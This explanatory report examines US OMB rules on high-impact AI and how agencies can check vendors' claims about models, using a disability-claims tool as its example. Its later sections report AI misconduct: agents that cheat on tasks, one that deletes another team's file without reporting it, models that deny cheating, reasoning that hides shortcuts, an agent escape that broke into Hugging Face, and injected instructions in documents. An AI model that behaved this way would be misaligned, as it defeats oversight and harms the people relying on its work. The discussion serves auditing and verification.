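# Can US Federal Agencies Verify How Vendors' AI Models Behave? The Minimum Practices for High-Impact AI

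## The federal rules on high-impact AI and the terms they use

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how federal agencies are managed, requires US agencies to follow minimum practices when they use artificial intelligence (AI) in decisions about people's rights or safety. Broadly, an agency must test the AI, assess its impact in writing, monitor it in use, and stop using it if it does not comply. But private companies own most of the strongest AI models and control how much of a model an agency can see.

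An agency that pays disability benefits might want to use a commercial language model to help decide claims. The model would read a claimant's medical records, identify evidence relevant to the legal standard for disability, and recommend allowing or denying the claim. A human examiner would then sign the decision. The vendor might assure the agency that the model is accurate and treats claimants the same regardless of race or sex. OMB's rules require the agency to verify some of this itself before using the model. How much it must verify depends on a few documents and the meaning of certain terms in them.

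### Whom OMB binds

OMB instructs agencies through numbered memoranda. The main one on AI is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21. It applies to executive departments, military departments, government corporations and the other executive branch agencies. It also applies to independent regulatory agencies, which a 2020 executive order on trustworthy AI had left out. It does not cover Congress's audit office, the Federal Election Commission or government-owned laboratories run by contractors.

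National security systems, broadly those that agencies use for intelligence, military command and weapons, also fall outside it. Separate policies govern AI in these systems, such as the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons. In June 2026 President Trump issued a further memorandum on AI for the national security agencies. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, described it as a call for deeper partnerships with AI companies.

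OMB partly exempts intelligence agencies from M-25-21. They don't have to identify their high-impact AI or follow the minimum practices, though OMB encourages them to follow the practices anyway. The exemption depends on the agency, not the system, so an intelligence agency that screens job applicants with AI has no duty under M-25-21 to test the tool, even if the tool has nothing to do with secrets. The Army does have that duty if it uses AI to screen applicants for ordinary civilian posts.

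OMB states in a footnote that M-25-21 "does not create rights or obligations for the public". A claimant who loses a disability case therefore has no right under M-25-21 to a tested model, and must seek a remedy under benefits law, civil rights law or the Constitution. OMB's rules bind the agency, and the vendor owes the agency only what a contract or another law requires.

### The memoranda since 2024

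In the AI in Government Act of 2020, Congress told OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organization, notes that the Biden and Trump administrations have each issued their own. Under Biden, OMB issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10, on 28 March 2024. It set minimum practices for rights-impacting AI and safety-impacting AI, and gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to apply them or stop using the AI. OMB issued a companion memorandum on buying AI, M-24-18, later that year.

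On 3 April 2025 the Trump administration replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, and M-24-18 with M-25-22. In the White House's announcement (2025), Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer said agencies had fallen behind in adopting AI, and blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". M-25-21 merged the two categories into one, high-impact AI, and gave agencies 365 days to document that they were following the new practices. That period ended on 3 April 2026, although Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* puts the deadline at 15 April.

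A third memorandum, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, deals mainly with large language models. OMB issued it on 11 December 2025 to carry out an executive order from that July, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Agencies must write two principles into their contracts for language models: truth-seeking, which covers factual accuracy and candor about uncertainty, and ideological neutrality. They must also consider whether to apply the same requirements to other AI models they buy, such as image generators, and to language models they develop themselves. M-26-04 lapses on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

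The disability tool falls under all three current memoranda. M-25-22 applies because the agency is buying AI. M-26-04 applies because the AI is a language model, whatever the agency plans to use it for. M-25-21's minimum practices apply because of the decisions the model will help make.

OMB does not seem to have changed these rules since. The White House list of OMB memoranda ran to M-26-15 in July 2026, and none of the eleven issued after M-26-04 had AI in its title. Agencies were still using the 2025 high-impact category in August, when the government's personnel office issued guidance on which uses of AI in hiring fall under it.

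On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order that replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in agencies' letters, websites, reports and policies, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the order leaves existing statutes, contracts and documents unchanged, and that for now SI covers the same technology as the statutory definition of AI. In December, Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still using "AI". All of OMB's memoranda use "AI", as do the sections that follow.

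### What makes AI high-impact

The definition has two parts, and a use has to meet both. First, the AI's output must serve as "a principal basis" for a decision or action. Second, that decision or action must have a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on something that OMB lists:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs;
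- access to vital government services or resources;
- people's health and safety;
- public safety or critical infrastructure;
- strategic assets, such as valuable property and classified information.

Disability claims easily meet the second part, since a denial cuts off a government benefit. It is harder to tell whether the AI is "a principal basis" for the decision, because OMB does not define that phrase. The word "a" implies that a decision can have several principal bases, so the AI need not be the only one or the most important. OMB also makes clear that a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, so a person's final sign-off does not exempt it. A tool that recommends "deny" to an examiner almost certainly counts as high-impact.

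Suppose the vendor removes the recommendation, so the model only summarizes the medical file. OMB accepts that AI can be part of the process behind a decision without being a principal basis for it. The tool is probably not high-impact if examiners read the whole file and use the summary as an index. But if they are short of time and decide from the summary alone, it becomes a principal basis for the decision, and the tool seems to be high-impact. The software is the same in both cases, so an agency cannot classify it from the vendor's description and has to know how its own staff use it.

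OMB lists fifteen groups of purposes that it presumes to be high-impact. They include diagnosing medical conditions, identifying criminal suspects, assessing risk in immigration cases, hiring and firing federal employees, and deciding claims for critical benefits. The list also includes translation that directly informs an agency's decision, so a model that translates a claimant's foreign medical records needs its own assessment.

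However, the presumption is weaker than it was in 2024. Under M-24-10, OMB presumed that AI was rights-impacting if an agency used it to "control or significantly influence" the outcome of a listed activity. Under M-25-21, the presumption covers AI that already serves as a principal basis for a decision, and whether it does is the point most likely to be in dispute. A file summary that sways examiners would have triggered the old presumption but may not trigger the new one.

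OMB also changed who can rebut the presumption. In 2024, only an agency's Chief AI Officer, who oversees compliance with the practices, could do so, based on a documented risk assessment. Now an "appropriate agency official" can make the determination and notify the Chief AI Officer in writing. The agency must still publish a summary of each determination, with its reasons.

Pre-employment screening is on OMB's list of purposes. Yet FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management advised agencies that AI which supports the evaluation of applicants, or checks quality before a job offer, likely falls outside the category that requires extra risk management. An agency that applied the same reasoning to benefits could describe many tools as "support" and not have to follow any of the minimum practices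 for them.

The definition is now broader in one respect and narrower in others. Rights-impacting AI had to concern "a specific individual or entity", a condition OMB has since dropped. The definition no longer includes harm to the climate or the environment, which counted under safety-impacting AI in 2024. The list of presumed purposes also lost some entries, including, according to Brookings, election infrastructure and the copying of a person's likeness without consent.

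### Seven practices in place of fifteen

For each high-impact use, unless an exemption or a waiver applies, OMB requires seven things of the agency:

1. It tests the AI before deployment and plans how to reduce the risks, with substitute methods if it has no access to the model, code or data.
2. It completes a written impact assessment, which covers the purpose, data, likely effects, costs and dates for reassessment, and which includes an independent reviewer's comments and the signature of whoever accepts the risk.
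3. It monitors the AI in use, through tests and periodic human review where feasible, to catch harms and changes in the system.
4. It trains the people who operate the AI to interpret the output and manage the risks.
5. It provides human oversight that suits the use and, when practicable, a fail-safe against significant harm.
6. It gives people whom a decision affects a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
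7. It gives users and the public a way to comment, where appropriate, and draws on the comments in its own decisions.

Four of the seven include a qualifier such as "where feasible" or "when appropriate", and the agency initially judges what is feasible or appropriate.

OMB's earlier memo, M-24-10, had a longer list. It set nine practices for all rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI and six more for rights-impacting AI only, so all fifteen would have applied to the disability tool.

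| Practice for rights-impacting AI in 2024 | What OMB did with it in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Kept it, and added costs, a reassessment schedule and a signature |
| Testing in a real-world context | Kept pre-deployment testing, on looser terms |
| Independent evaluation | Moved it into the impact assessment |
| Ongoing monitoring; risk review at least once a year; mitigation of new risks | Merged the three, without the yearly minimum |
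| Training of operators | Kept it |
| Human oversight | Kept it |
| Public notice in plain language | Dropped it |
| Assessment and mitigation of discrimination | Dropped it as a separate practice |
| Monitoring for discrimination | Merged it into general monitoring |
| Consultation of affected communities | Reduced it to a channel for feedback |
| Notice to people who receive an adverse decision | Dropped it |
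| Human review and remedy | Kept it |
| Opt-out in favor of a human | Dropped it, except in pilots |

The 2024 text set stricter requirements for testing. OMB wanted test conditions to mirror "as closely as possible" the conditions in which the AI would operate. Agencies had to show through the results that the AI would deliver its benefits and that its risks were under control. If they couldn't, they were not to use it. In M-25-21, OMB asks for testing and risk plans "that reflect expected real-world outcomes". An agency could meet that wording by testing on old, tidy claim files, which would have been hard to defend under the 2024 wording. OMB mentions testing in real-world conditions elsewhere in M-25-21, but only as something it encourages agencies to do with AI they have bought.

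The earlier OMB memorandum made independent evaluation a separate step. An office not directly involved in developing the system reviewed the impact assessment and test results, and had to determine that the benefits outweighed the risks. Under the current memorandum, a reviewer notes any concerns or gaps in the impact assessment for the official who accepts the risk, but no longer has to judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Both memoranda allow the reviewer to come from another part of the same agency, and neither requires anyone from outside the government.

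The checks for discrimination lost the most detail. Under M-24-10, the agency had to test whether the model performed markedly worse for some demographic groups than for others, and consider whether it could use other facts, such as a home address, as a stand-in for race. If the agency could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the AI for decisions. Under M-25-21, the impact assessment must still describe any data about legally protected groups and the possible effects on civil rights, and monitoring should pick up likely violations of civil rights law. But OMB does not tell the agency to compare error rates between groups. For the disability tool, that comparison is the most direct way to check the vendor's assurance that the model treats claimants alike. Civil rights statutes still bind the agency, so it may well have reason to run the comparison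 anyway.

The current rules drop almost all of the earlier requirements for notice and opt-out. In 2024, OMB required agencies to tell people when AI led to an adverse decision about them, such as a denial of benefits. Agencies also had to offer a convenient way to choose a human instead, where practicable, with exceptions for work such as fraud detection. Neither duty is among the seven minimum practices, though people in pilot programs should still be able to opt in or out when possible. The right to appeal remains, but it helps claimants less because they may never think to challenge a model's role in a decision unless some other law requires the agency to disclose it.

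The 2025 practice on training also omits the 2024 instruction for agencies to combat automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. This is a smaller loss, but an examiner who signs dozens of recommendations a day is at high risk of this bias.

The merger also added duties. Appeals and public feedback, once required only for rights-impacting AI, now extend to uses that affect safety, and a named person must sign to accept the risk. Brookings saw continuity between the two sets of memoranda, which is fair for the basic duties to test, assess, monitor and oversee AI, and to stop using it if it does not comply. But the cuts matter for an agency that buys its AI, because it could have given notice and offered an opt-out without the vendor's help. OMB kept the duties to test the AI, describe its training data and notice changes in the model,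 and for these the agency depends on what the vendor lets it see.

### Model, system and use

People in government and industry often use "the AI" to mean three different things: a model, a system or a use. OMB defines an AI model as a component of an information system that uses computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to produce outputs from inputs. A trained language model is one example. An AI system is the working software around the model. For disability claims, it consists of the model, the vendor's standing instructions to it, the search tool that fetches medical records, and the screen on which the examiner reads the recommendation. A use, or "use case" in OMB's terms, is the job the agency gives the system. M-25-21 does not define "use case", but the minimum practices apply to use cases.

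An agency can therefore have very different duties for different uses of the same model. The minimum practices don't apply when staff use it to draft internal emails, but all seven apply when it is used in the claims tool. Searching payment records for fraud is another use, and OMB's list of purposes presumed to be high-impact includes detecting fraud in government services. The agency may not have to start over for each use, since OMB encourages it to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks. However, deciding claims and detecting fraud are probably too different to qualify.

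The practices also cover only the functions that rely on AI, not the whole information system. They do not cover the software that prints the benefit checks. Nor do they cover a calculator that applies fixed income limits, because OMB does not consider a program AI if it only follows rules written by people. But even a small, simple statistical model that learned from past claims counts as AI, just as the largest language model does.

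It is less clear how the rules apply to ordinary office software. The statutory definition of an AI system, which OMB adopts, excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors. If an examiner pastes a medical file into a word processor's built-in assistant and asks whether the claimant can work, the product is still not an "AI system" under that definition. But OMB defines high-impact AI by how its output is used, without mentioning systems, so the better reading is that the examiner has created a high-impact use, which the agency may not know about.

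Because the duties apply to an agency's use of a model, no model is compliant or noncompliant in itself, and buying one from a vendor does not make the agency compliant. A developer can test how well its model reads medical text in general, but its tests seldom measure whether the model helps this agency's examiners reach correct decisions on this agency's claims.

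## What vendors claim, and what access it takes to check it

A vendor selling the disability tool could assure an agency that the model finds the relevant medical evidence in 95% of files, that it treats claimants alike whatever their race or sex, that it never invents a diagnosis or opens files outside the claim, and that its developer trained it only on lawfully obtained records. These assurances concern performance, differences between groups, general conduct, and how the developer made the model. The agency needs different evidence to check each one, and it can get some of that evidence only with the developer's help.

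### What counts as verification

To verify a claim, an agency needs evidence that would have been different if the claim were false. Suppose a vendor claims that its model finds the relevant evidence in 95% of files. The agency's own examiners could mark the relevant evidence in 1,000 old files, then run the files through the model and count how often it finds that evidence. If the true rate is only 80%, the count will almost certainly show that the vendor's claim is false.

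An agency can learn what to check from a vendor's documents, but receiving them does not verify the vendor's claims. A system card, which is a developer's published account of a model's training, tests and risks, could list a score of 95% even if the score were wrong.

An attestation, a signed statement that the claim is true, is slightly stronger evidence. A vendor that faces penalties for a false statement has a reason not to sign one, so its signature is some evidence that it believes the claim. But a vendor that has never tested the model on disability files could sign in good faith and be wrong.

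A compliance certification covers what the agency did. An official can truthfully record that staff tested the tool, assessed its impact and trained the examiners, even if the tool is biased.

Verification is also a matter of degree. A test on twenty files would expose a model that fails half the time, but it could not distinguish a model that succeeds 95% of the time from one that succeeds 90% of the time. Tests that the vendor runs and reports to the agency are harder to judge. If the vendor tested the product it sells and reported every result, a false claim would have produced different numbers. If the agency cannot know whether the vendor did so, it is still accepting an attestation, even if the vendor provides numbers.

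### Levels of access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort what an outside tester can see into four levels:

- Black-box access lets the tester send inputs and read outputs.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each word.
- White-box access covers the whole model: its weights (the numbers that training sets), its internal activity, and the ability to train it further.
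- Outside-the-box access covers the circumstances: training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

A system card is a limited form of outside-the-box access. Reasoning records, the text in which many models work through a problem before answering, are harder to classify because they are output, but the developer can show them in full, summarize them or withhold them.

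Even specialist testers seldom get the deeper kinds of access on this list. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reports that outside access to the most capable models is often limited to black-box queries and depends on the developer's discretion. It cites government institutes in the US and UK as exceptions that have had deeper access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that conditions have improved and some testers now see reasoning records, but that developers still give testers inconsistent access, information they often cannot verify, and days rather than weeks to work.

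Even a serious incident does not necessarily give outsiders much more access. In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions set in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. An agency buying a benefits tool should probably expect less access than these researchers had.

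### OMB's rule for agencies that cannot see inside

Under OMB's M-25-21, an agency without access to "the underlying AI source code, models, or data" must test the AI in other ways before deployment. OMB's examples are "querying the AI service and observing the outputs" and "providing evaluation data to the vendor and obtaining results".

The word "must" means that a closed model does not excuse an agency from testing. The rule is permissive in other respects. OMB joins the two examples with "or", so an agency could comply without querying the model itself. The rule also applies whenever an agency "does not have" access, whatever the reason, so an agency that never asked for access is in the same position as one that asked and was refused.

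Querying the service gives an agency much stronger verification than handing its files to the vendor, because the agency chooses the inputs and sees every output. A vendor that runs the test on the agency's files could use a different version of the model or leave out unfavorable results. It could also keep the files and train on them, which would make them unreliable for any later test. OMB recognizes this last risk elsewhere in M-25-21, where it encourages agencies to make sure that vendors are not training on known test data. A model trained that way can look accurate in tests and do worse in real use.

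An agency can fix much of this. It can withhold the correct answers, ask for the output on every file instead of a summary score, and then run a random sample of the files itself through the ordinary service. Some mismatch is normal, because language models can give different answers to the same question, but a consistent drop in accuracy would be a warning.

In M-26-04, eight months later, OMB advised agencies that buy language models to avoid, where practicable, compelling vendors to disclose "sensitive technical data, such as specific model weights". Developers guard weights closely because anyone who obtains them can copy the model. The advice is not a prohibition, and it concerns only the documents an agency requests to check for truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It also does not rule out inspecting a model that stays on the developer's servers. For example, under what Casper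 and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, the tester runs analyses on the model's internals through a restricted connection and cannot copy the weights.

OMB tells agencies to request, at a minimum, an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, guides for users, and a channel for feedback. None of these verifies how the model behaves. Depending on the planned use, an agency may also ask for the vendor's bias tests and how it ran them, its scores for honesty and accuracy, and the standing instructions that shape the model's answers.

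Many agencies buy from a reseller, or from an integrator that builds another firm's model into its own product, rather than from the developer. OMB acknowledges that the information they can get then depends on whether the developer will cooperate through the intermediary. An integrator selling the disability tool may have added a search function, a content filter and its own instructions to the model. The developer's model card does not cover these additions, and the integrator may know little about how the developer trained the model. OMB suggests that agencies ask intermediaries what controls they have added.

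Black-box testing solves part of the reseller problem, because the agency tests the whole product that its examiners will use. But if the tool misses a diagnosis, queries alone may not show whether the model omitted it, the search function never fetched the page containing it, or the filter removed it. The agency then doesn't know which company has to fix the error.

### Accuracy and differences between groups

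The value of each source of evidence depends on the kind of claim.

| Claim | Agency's own queries | Tests the vendor runs | System card | Reasoning records | White-box access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on a task | Measure it directly | Measure it, if the vendor tests the product it sells and reports everything | Gives general scores, seldom for the agency's task | Can help explain errors | Adds little on average accuracy, more on rare failures |
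| Differences between groups | Measure gaps in the output | Measure gaps, on the same condition | May give general bias scores | Can expose an openly biased reason, but not rule out a hidden one | Adds little to measuring a gap, may help find its cause |
| General conduct | Catch some breaches, cannot rule out others | Can cover more, but are hard for the agency to check | Reports the developer's own tests | Catch breaches that the model writes down | Helps detect familiar kinds of lie, much less so new ones |
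| How the model was made | Reveal very little | Reveal very little | Gives the developer's account, often incomplete | Reveal very little | Shows the finished model, not the data behind it |

Performance is the easiest claim to check from outside, since an agency can run the model on old files with known answers and count how many it gets right. The agency has less reason to rely on the scores in a system card, because a model trained on the test questions may score well from memory. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the 13 companies it scored adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with the tests they reported. The agency's own files are a better test as long as the developer has never had them.

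Differences between groups also show up in the outputs. Goyal and colleagues measured how much inside access helps an auditor find them. They trained 1,650 small classifiers, simple models that sort cases into two classes, and gave each a different gap between two groups. If *f(x)* is the model's prediction for person *x*, and *A* marks the group, the gap is

Δ = | average of *f(x)* where *A* = 1 − average of *f(x)* where *A* = 0 |.

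A second neural network acted as the auditor and estimated each gap from 4 to 100 queries. With a reasonably large auditor network, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Seeing the classifier's internal layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, because the gap is defined as a difference between two averages of outputs, which an auditor can estimate from enough outputs alone.

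These classifiers took only five numbers as input and are far simpler than a language model that reads a medical file, but the reasoning should carry over. The measure fits disability claims less well because it compares how often the model predicts "allow" for each group, and the groups may differ in what share of their members meet the legal standard. An agency would want to compare how often the model is wrong about each group. That is also a difference between averages of outputs, but the agency needs to know the correct decisions to calculate it.

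However, all this assumes the outputs are genuine. In a second experiment, Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer that cheats the auditor by returning the model's answer to a different input, chosen to look plausible. They scored detection on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An auditor that saw only the final answers scored about 0.5, however many queries it made. Access to the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, access to its last internal layer added another 0.06, and access to its first layer added another 0.05. So even with full access, the average auditor reached only about 0.7.

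An agency's practical defense is to give the vendor no chance to swap answers only on test files. A vendor that runs the test itself knows which files those are, but it may not know if the agency sends them through an ordinary account, mixed in with ordinary work.

### How the developer made the model

An agency can learn very little about a model's origins by querying it. OMB suggests that an agency might ask whether any training took place outside the United States and, if so, in which country. The model's answers about disability claims would probably look the same either way. White-box access would not help much, because the weights don't show where the developer trained the model. The agency needs outside-the-box access, such as access to training records, the training data, or people who worked on the model and will answer questions.

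With that kind of access, outsiders have found problems that developers missed. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who searched widely used training datasets and found hateful and child-abuse material. They also point out that if testers know an unrepresentative group labeled the training data, they know which biases to look for.

Public disclosure is a poor substitute for access, and it seems to be getting worse. Wan and colleagues' transparency index scores companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a developer names its main sources of data. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Aigazine's *IBM hits 95 on AI transparency index while industry average drops* lists scores of 46 for Anthropic, 41 for Google, 39 for Amazon, 35 for OpenAI and 31 for Meta. Training data was among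 the subjects companies disclosed least about.

The fall somewhat overstates the change, because Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators for 2025 and scored some companies for the first time. But some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs, which came third, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used for training, but did not in 2025. The models behind the scores are also out of date. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, all of which now have successors.

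The index also measures whether a company discloses something, not whether the disclosure is true. IBM's score of 95 means that a buyer receives unusually full documents. This helps an agency that has to describe a model's training data in its impact assessment, but the agency would still be taking IBM's word for most of it.

### Are black-box tests enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that they are not, at least for a rigorous audit. Their argument has roughly six premises:

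1. A model can receive far more different inputs than anyone could try, so testers must guess which ones matter.
2. Some failures occur only on inputs that typical tests miss, such as a hidden trigger phrase. Queries can prove that a failure exists but cannot prove that none does.
3. Good outputs can hide bad reasoning. A model may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still reason in a biased way, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the answers to it.
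4. Black-box explanations are unreliable. When someone asks a language model why it made a decision, its answer tends not to match how it actually reached the decision.
5. White-box and outside-the-box access allow methods that address these gaps. Testers can compute which inputs are most likely to break the model, look for concepts in its internal activity, retrain it to bring out dormant abilities, and trace faults to the data.
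6. Developers can grant such access without much added risk of leaks, through restricted connections, secure rooms on their own premises and confidentiality agreements like those of financial auditors.

The paper's conclusion is more modest than its title. The paper concludes that deeper access allows substantially more scrutiny, and that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing what access the auditor had.

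The second premise is hard to dispute, and the fourth matters directly to a claimant who wants to know why the tool recommended denial. The fifth is weaker in practice than it sounds. Casper and colleagues say that thorough analysis of a model's inner workings does not yet scale to large models. One of their examples is a model that flatters users by echoing their politics. If nobody could tell from the model's internal activity whether a user had said they were liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence against political flattery than any number of sample answers. The equivalent for the disability tool would be to show that its internal activity carries no trace of a claimant's race. But medical files contain many facts that correlate with race, such as home addresses and rates of particular diseases, so the trace would almost certainly be there, and finding it would not show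 that the model used it in its decisions.

The main reply is that an agency needs to know how many decisions come out wrong, and for whom, when its examiners use the tool on its claims. These are facts about outputs, so the agency does not need to know how the model works. The first premise is also weaker here, because the agency receives a fairly steady stream of similar files and is not asking how the model would respond to every possible input. A good sample of last year's files will resemble most of next year's.

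Cen and Alur give this view some support in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). They point out that querying an AI system is easy to repeat, works whatever is inside the system, and produces results faithful to how it behaves in practice. A card or a set of weights lacks that last advantage. But Cen and Alur call black-box access the minimum for an informative audit, and leave open when an auditor needs more.

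Whether testing on a sample of files is enough depends on how rare and how harmful the failure is. A sample will reveal an error that affects one file in ten, but probably not one that affects one in 50,000, always for people with the same uncommon disease, and those claimants may lose their benefits. New files can also differ from past ones. A dishonest representative might hide instructions in a medical report telling the model to recommend approval, and last year's files would contain no example of this. Testers can try such tricks through queries, but for this kind of search, Casper and colleagues have the better case in arguing for more than query access.

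Goyal and colleagues suggest making the disagreement more practical by treating access, queries and computing power as resources that can sometimes replace one another. An agency that cannot see inside a model might therefore negotiate for many more free queries. Their results suggest that this would be a good trade for measuring group differences but a bad one for detecting swapped answers.

### Honesty and staying within the task

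Claims about a model's general conduct are the hardest to check, because the vendor is promising that something will not happen in any of a very wide range of situations. Several findings from 2026 show how much can be checked with each kind of access.

Outside testers can tell models apart. For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the AI security company Gray Swan gave agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and counted the runs in which they cheated. It keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. One agent, assigned to free up space in a shared store of software, deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

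That nearly eightyfold range is strong evidence for testing from outside, because a buyer could act on it without seeing a model's weights. A developer's name is also a poor guide to how its models behave. Gray Swan recorded 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for its Gemini 4 Hydrogen, so an agency has to know exactly which model is in the product. Even then, the score is only a rough guide to how the model would behave in the disability tool. A model that can only read files and write recommendations cannot delete another team's work, but it might claim to have read 300 pages when it had skimmed 40.

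Asking a model whether it cheated is a weak check, because a model that cheated may deny it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had another AI model read the reasoning and actions of the models it tested and flag any step outside the rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds, since the monitor may miss some cases. When the testers asked the models about it afterwards, most would not admit what they had done.

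Reading the model's reasoning is better, but how reliable that reasoning is depends on how the developer trained the model. If the developer penalized the model during training whenever it mentioned a shortcut in its written reasoning, the model might learn to keep taking shortcuts without mentioning them. It would then seem to grow more honest to an agency that read only the reasoning records. To know how far to trust those records, the agency would have to ask the developer whether training had ever penalized what the model wrote in its reasoning.

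Even full white-box access would not currently give an agency a dependable lie detector. In a third experiment, Goyal and colleagues trained lie detectors on four openly available language models and scored them on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. Detectors trained on 3,000 transcripts without access to the models' internals averaged 0.90. Detectors with access to one internal layer reached 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Further layers added almost nothing. But detectors with full access fell from 0.99 to an average of 0.67 on kinds of lie absent from their training. On one kind, in which a model picks a wrong answer because the question seems harmful, two of the detectors did no better than guessing.

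A developer's own tests can cover more than outside tests, because the developer has the model first and can usually study it for longer. But the developer also sets the standard and judges whether the model has met it, and a buyer sees only the results the developer chooses to share.

An agency can also test a narrower claim than that a model will always stay within its authorized tasks, which it cannot verify. For example, it can use ordinary software to restrict the disability tool to the file the examiner is reviewing, then have staff try to make the tool open another claimant's file and see whether the software stops it. Honesty is harder to enforce this way, but the agency can require the tool to cite a page for every medical fact and have examiners check a sample of the citations against the file.

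## Testing before deployment under realistic conditions

An agency can find out how often the disability tool is wrong, and for whom, even if it can only send the tool files and read what comes back. OMB gives little guidance on how to do this, with only two sentences in M-25-21 on the pre-deployment test. The agency must test the AI, plan for its risks and identify the benefits it expects, but OMB sets no pass mark, minimum number of cases or measure of error. An agency could arguably comply by running twenty files and noting that the tool did well.

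The companion memorandum on purchasing, the Executive Office of the President's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025), is more exact. When an agency weighs vendors' proposals, it must test what they offer "to the greatest extent practicable". For its own evaluations, it must use data it has defined itself. The vendor should not have access to this data, and the data should be as similar as possible to what the system will process in use. If the vendor runs the test, the agency must monitor it closely and obtain results detailed enough to verify or reproduce, if practicable. These rules cover contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and older contracts that an agency extends after that date.

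Read together, the two memoranda call for a test on the agency's own cases, in conditions close to real use. Carrying out such a test mostly takes ordinary statistics and a lot of clerical work.

### Drawing the files and setting the correct answers

The agency starts with a random sample of recently closed claims. The sample should include badly scanned files, handwritten files and files with missing records, because the tool will have to process all of them in use. Staff then remove the decision letter and anything else added to the file after the decision, because the tool could otherwise copy the outcome from those documents.

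To establish the correct answer for each file, the agency can have two experienced examiners decide it again without seeing the original decision, the tool's recommendation or each other's answer. A third examiner settles any disagreement. The original decisions can't serve as the correct answers because examiners make mistakes too, and neither can the results of appeals, because claimants who appeal are not typical of all claimants. If the first two examiners disagree on 10% of the files, the law or the evidence is unclear in many of them, and an error rate of 3% for the tool means little. The agency should then report results separately for the files on which the two agreed.

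All this is more work than it sounds. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark, or standard set of test questions, built at Google from tasks most people find easy. The researchers gave each of 315 candidate questions to four people, who got about a fifth of the answers wrong, nearly always through their own mistakes rather than flaws in the questions. The researchers then audited 251 groups of related questions that had passed this stage and discarded 115 of them for ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers and similar defects. It is much harder to establish whether someone with chronic back pain can work than to answer these questions, which involved things like counting coffee mugs in a picture.

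### Two kinds of error, and the examiners' own record

Suppose the agency prepares 1,000 files in this way, and that 400 of the claimants meet the legal standard and 600 do not. It runs the tool once on each file and compares the recommendations with the correct answers. It can score the original examiners on the same files, since their decisions are already on record. The results might look like this:

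| | Tool alone | Original examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials, out of 400 valid claims | 28 (7%) | 36 (9%) |
| Wrong approvals, out of 600 invalid claims | 24 (4%) | 18 (3%) |
| All errors, out of 1,000 | 52 (5.2%) | 54 (5.4%) |

A vendor could truthfully call this tool 95% accurate even though it wrongly denies 7% of the people who qualify. A disabled person can lose their income because of a wrong denial. The agency has to decide before the test how it will weigh wrong denials against wrong approvals, or it will be tempted afterwards to pick whichever measure looks better.

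The comparison with examiners matters because a 7% rate of wrong denials may be an improvement. OMB asks for such a comparison in the impact assessment, where the agency sets the AI's expected benefits against its existing process. But the 7% is itself uncertain. For an error rate *p* measured on *n* files, the approximate 95% margin is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

With 28 errors in 400 files, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4.5% to 9.5%.

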